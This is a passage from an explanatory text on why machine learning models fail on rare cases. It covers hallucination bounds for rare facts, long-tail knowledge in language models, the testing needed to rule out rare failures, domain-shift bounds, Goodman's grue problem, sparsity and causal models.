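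The proof assumes that a learner cannot work out a single example's label from the other examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

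### Facts that appear only once

Language models have the same difficulty with facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. Kalai and Vempala derive a minimum rate at which some models will hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, about such facts, even if the training text contains no false statements and the world does not change after training.

Suppose that 20% of birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of the birthday facts in new text will be ones the model has not seen. A calibrated language model, here one whose probabilities for pieces of information match how often these occur in real text, must therefore give about 20% of its probability to unseen statements. It has no way to tell which of them are true. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, so almost all of that 20% goes to false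 statements. In general,

$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \frac{\text{facts seen exactly once}}{n}-\text{miscalibration}-\text{small terms}.$$

The small terms shrink as the training set grows and as possible falsehoods outnumber facts.

Hallucination is still avoidable, because a model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, though it is badly calibrated as a model of language. Kalai and Vempala point out that training after pretraining can also reduce hallucination while worsening calibration. Their bound does not explain errors on arithmetic, which follows rules, or on the titles of published papers, which usually appear many times on the web. Invented citations must have another cause, such as a model's limited capacity.

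In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the bound to models that answer prompts and can decline to answer. They prove that avoiding false statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Roughly, a model produces errors at least twice as often as it would misjudge whether a statement is valid, when half the statements it judges are valid.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the original bound using simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts seen exactly once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the rate could stay well below 100% without contradicting the bound. In further experiments, some with fine-tuned language models,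 they repeated as little as 5% of the training examples to make the model overconfident about them, which reduced hallucination by up to 40%.

### Rare facts in large language models

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's knowledge of a fact depends on how often the fact occurs in its training data. They counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

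People who could see the relevant text did best on the questions about rare facts, so those questions were not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to certain questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that training on those documents had caused the higher accuracy.

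Accuracy rose only slowly with model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that BLOOM would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people or a strong specialised system on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents in the training data.

That estimate now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts in Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original text that led up to it, and as recalled if the model could answer four questions about it without that text. The table gives percentages for Gemini 3 Pro.

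| | Facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the most-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5 | 99.5 |
| Recalled without reasoning, if stored | 63.3 | 84.6 |
| Recalled with reasoning, if stored | 83.4 | 95.9 |

Most rare facts were therefore stored in the model but were harder to retrieve, and reasoning closed part of the gap. These results do not contradict Kalai and Vempala's bound, because Wikipedia's facts are fairly prominent and probably appear more than once in the training data.

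Other recent tests also find that the strongest models usually know something about rare subjects. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), the three strongest models gave at least one verified answer to more than 97% of the 1,094 questions about long-tail facts, though their answers were often incomplete. *Beyond Questions* (2026) reports that a subject's popularity affects models differently. GPT-5.4 produced 47% of the known facts about the most popular subjects and 34% of those about the least popular, but its statements about the most popular subjects were less often correct (62% compared with 69%). Llama 4 Scout produced only about 9% of the facts regardless of popularity.

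### How many tests would reveal a rare failure?

Rare failures are also hard to detect. If a model fails with probability $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after $n$ passes, we set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, we would need about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one test failed. A model that fails once in a million requests would still fail about ten times a day if it handled ten million requests daily.

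Testers who know which cases are risky need far fewer tests. Suppose one case in 1,000 involves a drug interaction, and a model passes 3,000 tests drawn only from those cases. Its failure rate on them is then probably below 0.1%, so they add less than one failure per million cases overall. But these tests don't measure risks that the testers haven't thought of. The 3/n rule also requires the tests to come from the same distribution as the cases the model will handle in use.

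### A bound that can allow any error

Under a shift, we would like to use a model's error on the training distribution $P$ to limit its error on the new distribution $Q$. The best-known result of this kind is by Ben-David and colleagues (2010). Let $H$ be the set of models that training can choose from. For every model $h$ in $H$,

$$R_Q(h)\ \le\ R_P(h)+D+\lambda,$$

$$D=\max_{h,h'\in H}\big|\Pr_P(h\ne h')-\Pr_Q(h\ne h')\big|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{g\in H}\big[R_P(g)+R_Q(g)\big].$$

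$R_P(h)$ is the model's error rate on the training distribution, which we can estimate with a held-out test. $D$ measures how far the two distributions differ in ways that affect the models in $H$. It is large if two models that nearly always agree under $P$ often disagree under $Q$, and we can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any single model in $H$ can achieve on the two distributions. If the correct answers change between $P$ and $Q$, no model can do well on both, so $\lambda$ is large. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from $Q$.

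To prove the bound, let $g$ be the model that achieves $\lambda$. If $h$ is wrong on a case from $Q$, either $g$ is also wrong or the two models disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $D$ higher under $Q$ than under $P$, and whenever they disagree under $P$, at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

Suppose that $P$ and $Q$ have no inputs in common and that $H$ contains very flexible models. Two of them can then agree on every input from $P$ and disagree on every input from $Q$, which makes $D$ equal to 1. The bound is then uninformative because it allows any error rate up to 100%. Even a trivial change to the inputs can cause this. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) imagine a classifier of cats and dogs whose training pictures all have a red pixel in the top-left corner. If that pixel is yellow in every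 new picture, $D$ can be 1, although nobody would expect a real classifier to fail.

### Grue emeralds and the no-free-lunch theorem

The model could still fail, though, because the training pictures fit both the rule "name the animal" and the rule "name the animal if the corner is red, and the other animal if it is yellow". The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same problem in 1946. Something is "grue" if it is green until a certain date, say 1 January 2030, and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", but the two lead to different predictions for 2030.

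Goodman argued that "green" seems simpler than "grue" only because of our vocabulary. "Grue" means green until 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" means the reverse. We need a date to define "grue", but people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need one to define green, as "grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards".

The no-free-lunch theorem, associated with a 1996 paper by David Wolpert, makes a similar point mathematically. Suppose that ten inputs are missing from the training data and each has the label 0 or 1. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ ways to label them. Each input is labelled 1 in exactly half of these, so any learner, including a sophisticated network, gets five of the ten right on average across them, the same as tossing a coin.

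The theorem's average gives equal weight to every possible labelling, including a vast number with no pattern. It therefore proves that learning requires assumptions, but not that reasonable assumptions fail in the real world. Aguilar and colleagues note that assuming smoothness or sparsity is enough for the theorem not to apply. Such assumptions do not always determine how a pattern continues, since two smooth curves can agree across the training range and diverge beyond it.

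### Rules that depend on few features

Aaronson and colleagues offer one explanation of why generalisation often succeeds anyway. They call a rule $k$-sparse if it depends on at most $k$ of the available features. In their version of Goodman's puzzle, the features are the type of stone and the time. "Emeralds are green" depends only on the type, while "emeralds are grue" depends on both, so a learner that considers only 1-sparse rules will never choose the grue rule.

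They prove that if the true rule is $k$-sparse, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $k$-sparse rule that fits all the training records has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, provided that the number of records $m$ satisfies

$$m\ \ge\ C\,\frac{d+k\log N}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of features, $C$ is a constant, and $d$ measures how flexible the rules are once we know which features they use. The guarantee covers $P$ and any $Q$ that has the same joint distribution over the features used by the true rule and the learned one, even if all the other features change completely. Searching a million features instead of a thousand only doubles the term $k\log N$.

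The theorem would not hold without its condition on the learned rule's features, because a rule that uses both the animal and the corner pixel can fit the training pictures perfectly and still fail when the pixel changes. The theorem also does not show that networks find sparse rules. In the example with cows and camels, gradient descent gave weight to the background even though shape was enough.

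To illustrate this, Aaronson and colleagues trained models on census data from California to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then tested them on data from Texas. They varied a penalty that pushes a model to use fewer features. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two income groups, as a percentage.

| Average number of features used | New data from California | Texas |
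|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| 102 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| 311 | 87.7 | 86.5 |
| 702 | 87.6 | 77.3 |

Using all the features hardly changed accuracy in California but lowered it by about ten points in Texas. Sparsity explains at most part of this drop, because accuracy in Texas fell from 82.9% to 77.3% when the number of features rose only from 672 to 702. The weaker penalty also allowed larger weights, which could have caused much of that fall.

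The account also depends on which features we count, so it still faces Goodman's question about vocabulary. Aaronson and colleagues reply that we perceive the world through distinct channels, such as sight and hearing. They also extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few combinations of features, so that the result does not change if we rotate the coordinates. Neither version covers cases where a relevant feature falls outside its training range. For example, a storm stronger than any on record is unusual in its strength, which is the quantity a forecaster needs to predict.

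### Robustness and causal models

Another reply to the no-free-lunch theorem is that causal relationships stay the same when correlations change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. A causal model describes which variables influence which, so an agent can use it to predict the effect of changing one of them. The result holds regardless of how the agent was trained or designed.

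In the earlier river example, the flow depends on rainfall upstream and determines the reading of a gauge downstream. If the gauge jams, an agent that knows only how the three quantities vary together has no basis for deciding what to do, but an agent with the causal model can work out that the gauge no longer reflects the flow and rely on the rainfall instead.

The theorem gives a necessary condition for robustness, but no method for learning a causal model from data. Invariant risk minimisation was an attempt at such a method, with mixed results. The condition also applies only to agents that are robust to many shifts, so a model that still works with a new scanner may have no causal model of disease. A related paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), finds a similar exception for agents that consider only the immediate result of an action. Such agents can act optimally without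 learning how their actions change the world.

### What could help

More varied data can add cases missing from the training distribution, but more data of the same kind adds few of them. Kandpal and colleagues found that a fivefold increase in data usually brought only small gains on rare facts. They also found that the same facts were common or rare in all five collections of training text they compared, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so adding another web collection would mostly repeat familiar facts. A targeted search works better, as it does for rare concepts in pictures, and the Good–Turing estimate can help developers judge how much remains to be found.

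Simulation can supply cases that are too rare or dangerous to collect. Suppose a kind of case makes up one in a million training records but 1% of cases once the model is in use. In another of Aaronson and colleagues' theorems, the number of records needed grows in proportion to this mismatch, here a factor of 10,000. Adding simulated cases to raise the training share to 1% would remove that factor. But the simulator has to be accurate for the cases people have observed least. This is realistic for storms because the equations are known, but nobody has comparable equations for how customers would behave in an unprecedented financial crisis.

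Structure built into a model can help it handle new cases without examples of them, but only if that structure is correct. Aguilar and colleagues gave TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, data from a sine wave and asked it to continue the wave. Without retraining, its error was 226.2% when it received the plain input and 0.1% when it received the input's sine and cosine. The predictions made using the sine and cosine would have had an error of 99.8% if the data had come from a polynomial that nearly matches the sine wave in the training range.

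A system that learns at the time of use does not have to anticipate every case. It can look up rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models three paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia with each question, accuracy rose most for the rarest facts, although the retrieval program was slightly worse at finding text about them. For a new kind of case, labelled examples from $Q$ provide information that no amount of data from $P$ can, just as examining a single emerald in 2030 would show whether emeralds are green or grue. But these examples arrive only after the change has begun, so they cannot prevent the first mistakes.
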